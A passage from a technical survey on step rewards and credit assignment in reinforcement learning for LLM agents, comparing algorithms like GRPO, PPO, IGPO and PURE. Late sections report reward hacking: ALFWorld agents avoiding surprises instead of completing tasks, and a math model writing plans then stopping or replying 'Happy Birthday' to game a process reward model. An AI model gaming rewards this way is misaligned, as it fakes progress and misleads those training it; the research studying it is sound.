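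They also divide each sum by the square root of the number of gains in it. A sum of $n$ independent terms with equal variance has a standard deviation $\sqrt n$ times that of a single term, so early turns in long attempts, whose sums have the most terms, would otherwise tend to get the largest weights. The correction is only approximate if gains within an attempt are correlated.

They added the changes one at a time with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table shows average exact-match accuracy on four datasets of questions that require several searches.

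| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.0 |
| IGPO | 44.9 |
| Comparison at the same turn | 46.3 |
| Division by the square root | 46.7 |
| Adaptive clipping | 48.1 |

The first two changes raised the result from 1.1 points below GRPO to 0.7 points above it. However, Chen and colleagues describe IGPO as using probability gains and joint normalization, which was the weakest combination in Wang and colleagues' own tests. The later version of IGPO might have started from a higher score.

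Their changes also do not guarantee equal credit for equal totals, because an extra search still adds credit only if its gain exceeds the average at its turn number. In the example, A's first search gained less than B's. Only A reached a second and third search, so the method has nothing to compare those gains with and gives them zero. Without a discount, the step part of the weight is −0.58 for A's first search and +1 for B's.

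### Choosing which steps to compare

*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) describes the original GRPO method for step rewards as already normalizing over all steps in the group. Chen and colleagues compared the agent's transcripts to see whether grouping steps by turn number makes more sense. The average similarity between transcripts was 0.62 at the same turn and 0.38 at different turns. But same-turn similarity fell from 0.86 at the first turn to 0.42 at the fifth, so comparisons at later turns still mix quite different situations.

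*RTPO* (2026) warns that such mixing can even reverse the direction of an update. An agent that has already found the director's name will usually do better from there than one that has not. So when both are compared with the group average, a poor query by the first agent may get a positive weight and an excellent query by the second a negative one. GiGPO avoids this by comparing only steps taken from identical states, but identical states are rare in search.

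The choice matters even when the only reward is the outcome. Some training software copies an attempt's outcome to each of its turns and then normalizes over turns. As *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows, the mean then depends on length:

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i S_i R_i}{\sum_i S_i},$$

where $S_i$ is the number of turns in attempt $i$. With two successes of two turns each and two failures of six turns each, the mean is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Each turn in a success gets +1.73 and each turn in a failure gets −0.58, where ordinary GRPO would give +1 and −1.

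These weights sum to zero over all turns, but not necessarily over tool-call tokens. The paper proves that the total weight on tool-call tokens is negative whenever failed attempts contain more of them per turn than successful ones. This can happen even if most attempts succeed. Agents often try again after a tool returns an error, so failed attempts tend to contain extra calls. The update discourages all of them, including calls that worked.

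When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math problems with a tool, its accuracy first rose and then fell below that of a reference without tools. The model kept using the tool about as often, but a growing share of its calls failed. Their method adds the same number to the advantage of every tool-call token in a group, just enough to keep the average advantage of those tokens from being negative. Together with two other changes, this raised mean accuracy on six benchmarks by 3.6 points for that model and 4.6 points for a smaller one.

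### Clipping tokens or whole responses

IGPO computes a separate probability ratio for every token, while iStar computes one ratio for the whole response. If an update makes each token of a 100-token response 0.5 percent more likely, each token's ratio is 1.005, well inside a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. The ratio for the whole response is the product of the token ratios, about 1.65, which is above that range. If the advantage is positive, clipping then stops any further update to the entire response.

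Chen and colleagues also use one ratio per response, but they take the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.005 in this example and does not grow with length. However, the mean can hide a large change in a single token. If one token becomes 50 percent more likely and the other 99 stay the same, the mean is only 1.004. Response-level clipping would let the update for that token continue, while token-level clipping would stop it.

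A single ratio per response suits a step reward, because the reward also applies to the whole response. The turn-level update in *AT²PO* uses the same idea and provided most of that method's improvement. The drawback is that clipping then affects either the whole response or none of it. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that clipping whole sequences excludes a much larger share of tokens than GRPO does.

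The adaptive clipping in *A²TGPO* multiplies the width of the clipping range by

$$c_t = 1+\beta\big(2\sigma(\hat g_t)-1\big),$$

where $\hat g_t$ is the normalized information gain, $\beta$ sets the strength, and $\sigma$ here is the function that squeezes numbers into the range from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, a gain one standard deviation above average widens a range of ±0.2 to about ±0.25, and a gain one standard deviation below average narrows it to about ±0.15. This added 1.4 points in the experiment above. But a narrower range also limits how far an update can reduce the probability of a bad search.

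The way the loss is averaged also affects how much each part of the text counts. iStar averages over responses, so a 30-token query counts as much as a 300-token one. IGPO averages over the tokens in each attempt and then over attempts. *ProCredit* averages over all tokens at once, which gives long attempts more influence. In the experiments of *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, the total weight on tool calls in 73.6 percent of batches was positive when every attempt counted equally but negative when the loss was averaged over all tokens at once.

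### What normalization does to reward shaping

With exact values, potential-based shaping leaves every advantage unchanged. If the potential is zero at the end, shaping lowers $Q$ and $V$ by the same amount:

$$A'(s,a) = \big[Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)\big]-\big[V(s)-\Phi(s)\big] = A(s,a).$$

Suppose the film agent's chance of success is 0.5 on average and 0.6 after a particular query, so the query's advantage is +0.1. If the potential is also 0.5, shaping lowers the two values to 0 and 0.1, and the advantage is still +0.1. This result requires counting later rewards. A weight that uses only the step's own shaping reward is not guaranteed to match the advantage unless the potential equals the true value.

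Ordinary GRPO on each attempt's total reward also cancels this kind of shaping. Without a discount, shaping lowers every total by the same starting potential, and subtracting the group mean removes that shared amount. IGPO subtracts the mean from each gain before summing, so the total subtracted depends on the attempt's length and the shaping doesn't cancel.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem if the potential is not zero at the end. Suppose four attempts all fail and end up with shaping bonuses of 0.09, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.01. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Bonuses 100 times smaller would produce the same advantages. When every attempt fails, a bonus that is tiny compared with the reward for success can therefore have as much influence on training as success would.

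In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, independent researcher Wang (2026) showed how badly this can go. Agents in ALFWorld, a household simulation, had to predict features of their next observation and earned a reward whenever their accuracy increased from one step to the next. These rewards could add at most 0.1 to an attempt's total, while completing the task earned 10.

All eleven runs that kept this reward and the usual normalization collapsed. The ALFWorld agents ended up avoiding surprises, predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Reducing the maximum bonus from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 still left success at 0 or 1 percent. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of training without the prediction reward, but not above it.

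The software in these experiments normalized over all steps in the group, up to about 200 at a time. This allowed more extreme weights than normalizing over four attempts, because a value can be at most 1.5 standard deviations from the mean in a set of four, but up to about 14 in a set of 200.

Ng and colleagues' theorem did not cover this reward in the first place, because the potential depended on the agent's own predictions and changed as the agent learned. For the same reason, the theorem does not cover IGPO, which uses the policy's own probability of the correct answer. Xie and colleagues use a separate teacher model in *TIPS* and describe their shaping as policy-invariant. But that guarantee applies to the rewards before normalization. Dividing them by a group's standard deviation could still magnify small differences.

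Magnifying small differences can also be useful. Ma and colleagues do not set the final potential to zero, and they divide each attempt's score by the group's standard deviation, so when every attempt fails, those that passed more checks can get a large positive advantage. An agent has to complete part of the task to earn this reward and cannot get it by making its surroundings predictable. Successful attempts still score higher than failed ones, and they show that the best policies stay the same if the task is solvable. They compute the separate turn advantage without the division, so small differences in progress between turns stay small.

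## How results change with the learning algorithm

A step reward that improves training under one algorithm can have no effect, or make training worse, under another. The progress rewards in *ProCredit* helped with a GRPO-style update, but with GiGPO's default discount the agent performed far worse than with ordinary GRPO. Only comparisons within a single study can show such effects. Zhang, who reviewed 56 credit-assignment methods, chose not to rank them by their published scores.

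### Turn rewards with GRPO and PPO

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested turn rewards with both GRPO and PPO in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*. For each algorithm, they compared rewarding only the outcome, giving one reward at the end that adds the turn scores to the outcome, and rewarding each turn separately.

In the GRPO experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered trivia questions with a single Wikipedia search. The search turn earned 0.2 if the search ran without an error and 0.5 if the results contained the answer. The outcome reward depended on the final answer and the formatting. Their version of the algorithm, MT-GRPO, normalizes the two kinds of reward separately and gives the two turns the advantages

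$$A_{\text{search}} = A^I + \alpha A^O, \qquad A_{\text{answer}} = A^O,$$

where $A^I$ comes from the search reward, $A^O$ from the outcome reward, and $\alpha$ is a discount.

The agent trained with MT-GRPO answered 50.1 percent of validation questions exactly right, compared with 33.5 percent for the agent trained with the merged reward and zero for the one trained with the outcome reward. The outcome-reward agent had stopped searching and did worse than the untrained model, so its score is weak evidence about turn rewards. The comparison with the merged reward is more informative because both agents received rewards for searching as well as for the answer.

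MT-GRPO is hard to extend to longer tasks. It compares alternative responses from the same state, so it needs a full group of responses at every turn before the last. With the group size of 21 used here, a four-turn task would take 21³ = 9,261 attempts per question. All attempts must also have the same number of turns.

For searches of up to four turns, Wei and colleagues therefore used PPO, with different reward rules. A language-model judge that saw the correct answer scored each search turn. It gave +0.1 for correct formatting or −0.2 for incorrect formatting, added 0.3 if the results were useful, and subtracted 0.1 for every search so far, including the current one. So a well-formatted, useful search earns +0.3 if it comes first and +0.1 if it comes third.

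They also tried a "turn-decomposed" PPO, which splits each attempt into one training example per turn. The table shows exact-match accuracy in percent, averaged over seven question-answering datasets.

| Reward | PPO on whole attempts | PPO on separate turns |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 43.2 | 33.5 |
| Merged | 41.9 | 28.0 |
| Separate reward for each turn | 44.7 | 29.3 |

Turn rewards raised accuracy by 1.5 points in the first column and lowered it by 4.2 in the second. The agents trained on separate turns often earned high turn scores but then gave wrong answers, probably because each search was a separate training example with its own reward, so nothing encouraged searches that would help with the final answer.

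The comparison in the first column is less controlled because the outcome-only result comes from a publicly released model, and the merged result comes from an earlier paper that used different turn rewards. Wei and colleagues report a merged average of 42.9, but the seven scores they list average 41.9.

Turn rewards had a clearer effect on stability than on accuracy. Over five training runs, PPO with outcome or merged rewards varied widely and sometimes got worse late in training, while PPO with turn rewards kept improving. The agent with turn rewards also formatted 99.9 percent of its attempts correctly, compared with 89.5 percent for the outcome-only agent. The judge rewarded formatting directly, so part of the accuracy gain may come from fewer malformed answers. Removing the penalty for searching made the number of searches erratic, and tripling it reduced accuracy.

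These search experiments cannot show which algorithm benefits more from turn rewards, because they used different tasks and reward rules. A third experiment, on Sokoban with a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, comes closer to a direct comparison. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Reward | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| Merged | 25.8 | 50.8 |
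| Separate reward for each turn | not tested | 65.6 |

The merged reward added 18.0 points with GRPO and 12.5 with PPO. Switching from GRPO to PPO with outcome rewards added 30.5 points, more than either gain from the merged reward. Each puzzle had only one box, so the agent earned the bonus for pushing a box onto a target only by solving the puzzle. The remaining signals were a reward for well-structured output and a small penalty for each step without a solution. The agents may therefore have learned mainly to write valid, purposeful moves rather than to choose good pushes.

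### Denser rewards in text games

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied how often the agent received a reward. They used TextWorld, which generates text adventure games and can reward intermediate progress as well as completion. The table shows the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which solved 29 percent of the games before training.

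| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (completion only) | 41 | 35 |
| 2.89 | 29 | 55 |
| 1.17 | 58 | 55 |

The middle setting added 20 points with RLOO, but with PPO it eliminated all the agent's gains from training. Each figure comes from 100 test games, so its standard error is about five points. The choice of test games cannot explain such large, opposite effects, although another training run could give different results. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that developers should adjust reward density to suit the algorithm.

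If RLOO gave every step of an attempt the same advantage here, as it normally does, the agent could learn from the denser rewards which attempts had got further, but not which steps had helped. Knowing only which attempts got further can still be valuable. In another experiment, Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a coding agent with GRPO and rewarded it only at the end of each attempt. The agent scored 22 percent when rewarded for the fraction of tests it passed, but 4.2 percent, hardly better than with no training, when rewarded only for passing them all. Some of the benefit that papers attribute to step rewards may likewise come from giving partial credit to failed attempts.

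### iStar with three algorithms

Liu and colleagues added the implicit step rewards of iStar to RLOO, REINFORCE++ and GRPO, with one training run for each combination. Success rose with all three algorithms on both WebShop and VisualSokoban. They show the gains for REINFORCE++ and GRPO only in a chart.

For RLOO, the paper's text reports a gain of 6.3 percent on both benchmarks. But the gains calculated from its table of single-run results are 12.5 points on WebShop and 7.1 on VisualSokoban, and those calculated from the averages over three runs are 9.1 and 5.4. The results consistently show a gain, but its size is too uncertain to say which algorithm benefits most.

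None of the three algorithms has a critic, so the results provide little evidence about how iStar would work with PPO. The PPO experiments with *AgentPRM* used only the score of the final step, so they do not show how learned step rewards in general work with PPO.

The kind of step reward also mattered. Adding VisualSokoban's built-in step penalties to RLOO raised success by only 1.6 points, far less than iStar did. Even an exact reward can therefore add little if it treats most steps alike.

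### How far the algorithms differ without step rewards

A gain from step rewards is easier to judge when compared with the differences between algorithms that use only outcome rewards. Those differences were very large in TextWorld, where Wang and Ammanabrolu trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes on games with a four-step solution and on larger games with an eight-step solution. The table shows success rates in percent.

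| Algorithm | 1.5B, four steps | 1.5B, eight steps | 7B, four steps | 7B, eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15 | 1 | 65 | 28 |
| PPO | 88 | 59 | 98 | 72 |
| RLOO | 51 | 0 | 97 | 47 |
| REINFORCE++ | 18 | 0 | 72 | 33 |
| GRPO | 18 | 2 | 79 | 36 |

PPO's lead partly reflects more careful tuning. Wang and Ammanabrolu searched broadly for good PPO settings on the four-step games. Even among the eight settings they list as the best, success ranged from 43 to 90 percent, a 47-point spread that is larger than most published gains from step rewards. In their final advice, they rank both PPO and GRPO above RLOO, but GRPO did worse than RLOO in three of the four table columns.

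On the hard social dialogues of SOTOPIA, the importance of the algorithm depended on the agent's conversation partner. These are goal scores out of 10 for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Partner is a copy of the agent | Partner is GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 5.70 | 6.09 |
| REINFORCE++ | 6.17 | 6.38 |
| PPO | 6.63 | 6.27 |
| GRPO | 6.97 | 6.42 |
| GRPO with iStar | 7.11 | 6.76 |

When the agent talked to a copy of itself, the choice of algorithm changed the score by up to 1.27 points. iStar added 0.14 to GRPO, which is less than the variation between training runs. With GPT-4o as the partner, the outcome-only algorithms were within 0.33 points of each other, and iStar added 0.34. The step rewards made a bigger difference on WebShop, where PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ all scored between 77.0 and 80.1 percent, while RLOO with iStar reached 86.5.

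Wang and colleagues tried IGPO's information-gain reward with only one style of update. The later *A²TGPO* experiments suggest that the update matters, because training with the same kind of reward went from performing worse than GRPO to performing better when the normalization and clipping changed.

Rankings of algorithms may also depend on how many attempts a test allows and how many turns each attempt can have. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a measure that varies both numbers, for GRPO as well as step-level methods such as GiGPO. An algorithm that makes an agent more consistent could rank first when the agent gets one attempt but not when it gets many.

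### Treating a whole turn as one action

In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) kept the reward but changed PPO's actions from single tokens to whole turns. In PPO for language models, the critic usually predicts a value at every token. Within a response, each new state adds one token to the text, but between responses the environment may add hundreds at once. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that this mixture makes the critic less accurate.

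Turn-PPO predicts a value once per turn, at the last token the agent reads before it responds. GAE then gives one advantage for the whole response, and clipping also applies to the response as a whole. Turn-PPO takes no longer to compute than token-level PPO. The table shows average rewards, which are on different scales for the two tasks.

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
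| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

PPO avoided the crashes both with and without the turn-level unit. The turn-level unit added at most 0.03 on WebShop and considerably more on Sokoban. Letting the Qwen3 model reason at length hurt results far more than choosing the wrong unit, because its reasoning started out too long and did not get shorter.

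Li, Zhou and colleagues tried to stop GRPO from crashing on WebShop. Removing the division by the standard deviation did not help, and neither did removing the penalty for moving away from the original model. Using more questions with fewer attempts at each only delayed the crash. They attribute the crash to noisy group estimates and to using the same advantage for every turn. GRPO did well on both WebShop and VisualSokoban in the iStar experiments, so these weaknesses do not always lead to a crash.

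On WebShop, the algorithms also divided each batch of 256 attempts differently. GRPO made 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks because it needed several attempts per task to estimate its averages. PPO worked best with one attempt at each of 256 tasks, probably because the variety helped its critic generalize.

Treating each turn, rather than each token, as one step also makes discounting practical. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 per turn, a step ten turns before a reward still receives about 90 percent of it. With the same factor per token, a token 1,000 tokens before the reward receives about 0.004 percent, so the start of a long attempt gets almost no signal. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that token-level PPO needed both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to be 1, while Turn-PPO worked best with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$. With $\lambda$ below 1, a rise in the predicted value after a good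 search adds directly to the credit for that search, even without a separate step reward.

### What a critic does with step rewards

A good critic can make some differences between reward schemes disappear. In their search experiments, Wei and colleagues set $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1. If $r_k$ is the score for turn $k$ and $R$ is the outcome reward, the advantage at turn $t$ with separate turn rewards is

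$$A_t = R + \sum_{k \ge t} r_k - V(s_t).$$

With a merged reward, the sum also includes the scores from before turn $t$. Those scores are already fixed by turn $t$, so a perfect critic would include them in its prediction, and subtracting that prediction from the sum would remove them.

Suppose an agent makes three searches that score +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1, then answers correctly for a reward of 1. Before the third search, the critic predicts 0.7 from the rest of the attempt. With separate rewards, the advantage of that search is 0.1 + 1 − 0.7 = +0.4. With a merged reward, the total is 1.3 and the critic predicts 0.9, which is the 0.2 from the first two searches plus 0.7, so the advantage is again +0.4.

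In practice, a critic has to estimate the earlier scores from the transcript, without the answer the judge used to assign them. With separate rewards, the critic doesn't have to make this estimate, so the advantages are less noisy. GRPO has no critic to subtract the earlier scores, so merging them loses information about when the agent earned them. This may be why separate rewards beat merged ones by 16.6 points with GRPO but by only 2.8 with PPO in the search experiments, though the tasks also differed.

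Dense rewards can also make the critic's task harder, because it must predict every future bonus as well as the outcome. If it predicts bonuses in the wrong places, it gives useful steps a negative advantage. This could explain why PPO did badly with the middle reward density in TextWorld. Alternatively, the agent may have learned to collect the intermediate rewards without finishing the games. The success rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

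Group-relative methods avoid errors from a critic, but their averages often mix steps from different situations. The search step in MT-GRPO's two-turn task avoided this problem because every search in a group started from the same question.

### Learning from reused data

Training systems often split a batch of attempts into several parts and update the model after each one, so by the last part the model differs from the one that produced the data. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, studied how this can ruin training. In one run of token-level PPO with a search agent, the critic's advantages varied wildly between steps 250 and 300, and the share of valid tool calls collapsed. The gradient then exploded and the success rate fell. Shortly before the collapse, the probability ratios had become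 erratic on tokens that only marked the output format.

SORL makes two changes. The first replaces the per-token ratios in a turn with their geometric mean but, unlike Turn-PPO, keeps the critic and the advantages at the token level. This change reduced the size of the gradient by several orders of magnitude, but success still dropped sharply at times.

The second change shrinks the update when clipping removes a lot of the gradient. If $g$ is the usual gradient and $C$ is the part that clipping removed, the new gradient is

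$$g' = \frac{g}{\max(\lVert C \rVert, 1)}.$$

For example, when $C$ has a length of 4, the gradient is a quarter of its usual size. A large $C$ suggests that the model has moved far from the one that produced the data, so the batch is less reliable.

In results averaged over three runs, PPO with both changes no longer collapsed on two question-answering datasets. GRPO became stable with only the second change. In a test on medical questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the stabilized GRPO averaged 55.3 percent and the stabilized PPO 53.9 percent. The best-scoring version in this test did not treat turns as units. PPO's large lead in TextWorld therefore does not carry over to every task and implementation.

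Li, Elmahdy and colleagues scored whole attempts and did not test step rewards. Reusing data can also make step rewards outdated. Suppose a system computes IGPO's information gains once and then makes eight updates. A search may have earned +0.8 because it gave the model new information. By the eighth update, the model may be more likely to produce the correct answer without the search, so the same search would earn only +0.3. The probability ratio corrects for the change in how likely the model is to write that query, but not for the change in the reward.

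Advantages from a critic go out of date in the same way, because they depend on what the earlier policy would have done next. iStar's rewards compare the reward model with the policy that produced the attempts, so they also become less accurate as the policy changes. Liu and colleagues limit the problem by training both models on fresh attempts. A reward for passing a test or finding a reference document does not go out of date, because later training doesn't change the result.

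## Testing whether step rewards credit the right steps

A step reward can improve training without measuring what each step contributed. In *SPA-RL*, a simple check for executable actions helped as much as the learned contributions. In ITPO's math tutoring experiment, randomly splitting the outcome among the turns worked slightly better than the learned turn rewards. An accurate reward can also fail to improve training, because discounting or normalization can distort it before the update. Comparing trained agents therefore shows only whether a reward helps, and testing whether it credits the right steps requires separate evidence about what the steps did.

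### Swapping one action and rerunning

The most direct test changes one action and keeps everything else the same. The tester restores the agent's situation before a step, including files, running programs and login state. The agent takes its original action and finishes the task many times, then does the same with a different action from the same restored situation. The difference between the average outcomes is the effect of the action. Zhang defines this effect as

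$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(a') \,\big|\, z,\; a' \sim q,\; \rho\big],$$

where $z$ is the restored situation, $a$ the original action, and $a'$ a replacement drawn from a stated distribution $q$. The symbol $\rho$ covers everything that happens afterward, such as which policy finishes the task, how many steps it may take and how the checker scores the result. Zhang proves that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$ if both branches start from the same state and follow the same rules. Using the same random numbers in both branches may reduce the noise, and it does not change what the test measures.

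The choice of replacement can change even the sign of the result. Suppose the film agent has a 0.6 chance of success after a particular query, compared with 0.5 after an average query of its own, 0.8 after the best available query, and 0.2 if it answers immediately. The query's effect is then +0.1, −0.2 or +0.4, respectively. $\Delta$ equals the advantage $A$ when the agent's own policy both supplies the replacement and finishes the task, so this is the right comparison for a step reward meant to estimate $A$.

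A test needs only a sample of steps, so it can rerun each one more times than would be practical in training. With too few reruns, noise can make a good reward look bad. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15 and success rates are near one half, even a perfect step reward would correlate with the measured effects at only about 0.65 with 16 reruns of each action, and about 0.86 with 64. Zhang also recommends running the same action in both branches, which shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.

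### When a log does not show the sign

Restoring states is expensive, so researchers may prefer to estimate credit from logs of finished attempts. Zhang uses a hidden coin to show how this can fail. In a concrete version of the example, the agent searches when the coin lands heads and answers from memory when it lands tails. It succeeds every time. The log therefore contains about equal numbers of successful searches and successful answers from memory, and two very different worlds could have produced it:

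| Coin | Action in the log | Reward in the log | Reward for the other action, world 1 | Reward for the other action, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Search | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | Answer from memory | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, searching always works and answering from memory works only on tails, so searching raises the average chance of success from one half to one. In world 2, answering from memory always works and searching works only on heads, so searching lowers the average chance from one to one half. Both worlds produce the same logs, so no amount of logged data can show whether searching helps or hurts.

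The example depends on the coin influencing the action but not appearing in the log. A language model's response depends on its input and random sampling. If the log keeps the entire input, the choice between two actions after the same history works like a randomized experiment, so their outcomes can be compared fairly. Zhang gives two general conditions for comparing logged actions. No unrecorded factor may influence both the action and the outcome, and each action must have had some chance of being chosen.

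Logs often leave out information that influenced both the agent's move and whether that move would work. In iStar's VisualSokoban experiment, the missing information was the board, which the agent saw as an image while the reward model read only text. A log that drops the agent's reasoning or mixes attempts from different versions of the policy can cause the same problem.

Choudhury found that even complete logs rarely contain the same history twice, so analysts have to combine similar histories. This can hide differences such as whether a household agent has already heated its mug. Restoring a state avoids this problem because the tester can take a second action from that state instead of searching the logs for one.

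### What published experiments report

Most papers test whether a method helps, but many leave out information needed to judge the size of the benefit. Zhang read 42 credit-assignment papers in full and recorded what each one reported:

| Information reported | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that scores whole attempts | 40 |
| Test that isolates the credit-assignment component | 39 |
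| Extra cost of the method, as a number | 21 |
| Fully matched model, data and budget | 19 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Another 21 papers only partly matched the model, data and budget across the methods they compared. If the new method used more computation, its lead may come from the extra computation rather than from better credit assignment.

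Papers usually isolate the component they are testing, but only 10 of the 42 repeated the training. Seven others repeated only the evaluation, which shows how much a trained model's score varies between tests but not how much scores vary between training runs. Two training runs of the same method can differ by more than two points, so a two-point gain from a single run may be due to chance. Repeated training was more common in papers on agents, including multi-agent systems (9 of 27), than in papers on reasoning (1 of 15). The 42 papers are not a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field.

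Zhang also proposes a reporting form where authors record which replacement action they used for comparison, how they restored the state, and what result would disprove their claim. Other authors and reviewers have not yet tested the form.

### Testing reward models on single tool calls

A test that takes fewer resources gives a reward model two possible actions and checks whether it picks the right one. It tests single steps, whereas *AgentRM* compared reward models by their choices among finished attempts. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) built 984 such cases for *ToolPRMBench* from four existing collections of tool-use tasks. They note that step-level tests already existed for mathematics and web navigation, but not for agents that use many kinds of tools.

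The wrong actions came from two methods. In the first, a model receives the correct history up to some step and proposes the next action. If its proposal differs in meaning from the reference action, the two form a case. In the second, the agent attempts the whole task. If the attempt fails, a language model that sees the reference solution finds the first mistake and writes a correction. This method captures errors that build on earlier steps.

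In one case, a user asks an agent to copy some files into another folder. This version of the copy command works only with files in the current folder, so the correct action is to change folders first. The tempting mistake is to pass full file paths to the command. Choosing the correct action requires knowledge of the tool's rules as well as the user's intention.

Three language models then checked whether each supposedly correct action was better. The researchers kept the cases that all three approved, discarded those that all three rejected, and had people check some of the disputed ones. In a sample of 100 verified cases, people agreed with the labels 96 percent of the time.

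The table shows how often each model chose the correct action, in percent. Guessing would score 50. ToolPRM-GRPO is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Li and colleagues trained with GRPO on other cases from BFCL and ToolSandbox.

| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
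| Qwen3-4B, untrained for this task | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |
| *Math-Shepherd* | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| *Web-Shepherd* | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |

Reward models made for math and web navigation performed close to chance overall, so skill at judging steps in one kind of task did not transfer well. The specialized model had the highest average, but its lead came entirely from BFCL, one of the two collections it trained on. On GTA and ToolTalk, which it had not trained on, it scored above the untrained version but below both GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

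GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both helped verify the labels, yet on BFCL they preferred the action labeled wrong more than half the time. Disputed cases may explain part of this, but the result also casts doubt on the BFCL labels. If those labels contain systematic errors, the specialized model may have learned to reproduce them.

Scores on the benchmark predicted how useful a model was for search. When Li and colleagues used the models to choose the best of eight options on GTA and BFCL, higher-scoring models brought larger gains, and models that scored below 50 percent often made results worse. They did not test whether the scores also predict gains when the models supply rewards for training, where an agent can gradually discover which mistakes a reward model fails to detect.

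The benchmark also tests whether an action is correct, not how much it contributed. A correct but unnecessary call may have no effect on the outcome, and an agent may easily recover from a wrong one. Rerunning both actions of each pair from the same state would measure the difference in outcome.

### Collecting step rewards without finishing

An agent can exploit a step reward by repeating easy steps, such as tool calls that each earn a bonus. It can also stop before a step likely to lose points. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw this in mathematics. They trained a process reward model on the 800,000 human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, then used its scores as rewards.

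The following scores come from one of their training examples. The first three steps plan the solution, and the next six carry it out. The third column adds each step's score to all later scores, as in ordinary reinforcement learning without a discount. The last column shows a softened form of their alternative, PURE.

| Step | PRM score | Sum from this step on | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
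| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The PRM correctly gives a negative score to step 5, the first wrong step. The individual scores are reasonable, but adding them up strongly encourages planning and discourages every attempt to solve the problem. As a result, the model learned to write plans and stop.

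PURE values a solution by its worst step. If $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $w$ is the worst of the $n$ steps, the return is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w.\end{cases}$$

In the example, steps 1 to 7 would each get −0.70, and the last two would get zero. Extra planning can no longer make up for a mistake. To implement this with ordinary training code, PURE replaces each score with

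$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and adds up the new scores as usual. Low scores get most of the weight, and as $T$ approaches zero the sum approaches the exact minimum. The table uses $T = 1$, while the main experiments used 0.1.

When step rewards were summed in the ordinary way, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model collapsed at training step 25. Its average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent by training step 80. PURE reached 49.3 percent with rewards from the process reward model (PRM) alone, compared with 48.3 percent for rewards based on final answers. A mixture of the two reached 53.3 percent, although correct answers were available for only a tenth of its training problems. Nearly all of the mixture's lead came from one benchmark, AMC23. On the other four, all three versions averaged between 45 and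 46 percent.

PURE delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. At training step 270, with the PRM as the only source of reward, the PRM's rewards rose while accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step without access to what follows, so a harmless sentence can score high even if nothing comes after it. Taking the minimum step score does not help when the only step has a high score. Including final-answer rewards for a tenth of the problems prevented this failure.

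Another version failed because it subtracted a baseline, the average step score, at every step. This penalized solutions with more steps, much as IGPO's normalization penalizes each extra search. The model therefore put everything into one very long step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to score.

Final-answer rewards can also fail. In one run with a mixture of rewards, the final-answer checker began accepting long, repetitive solutions as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

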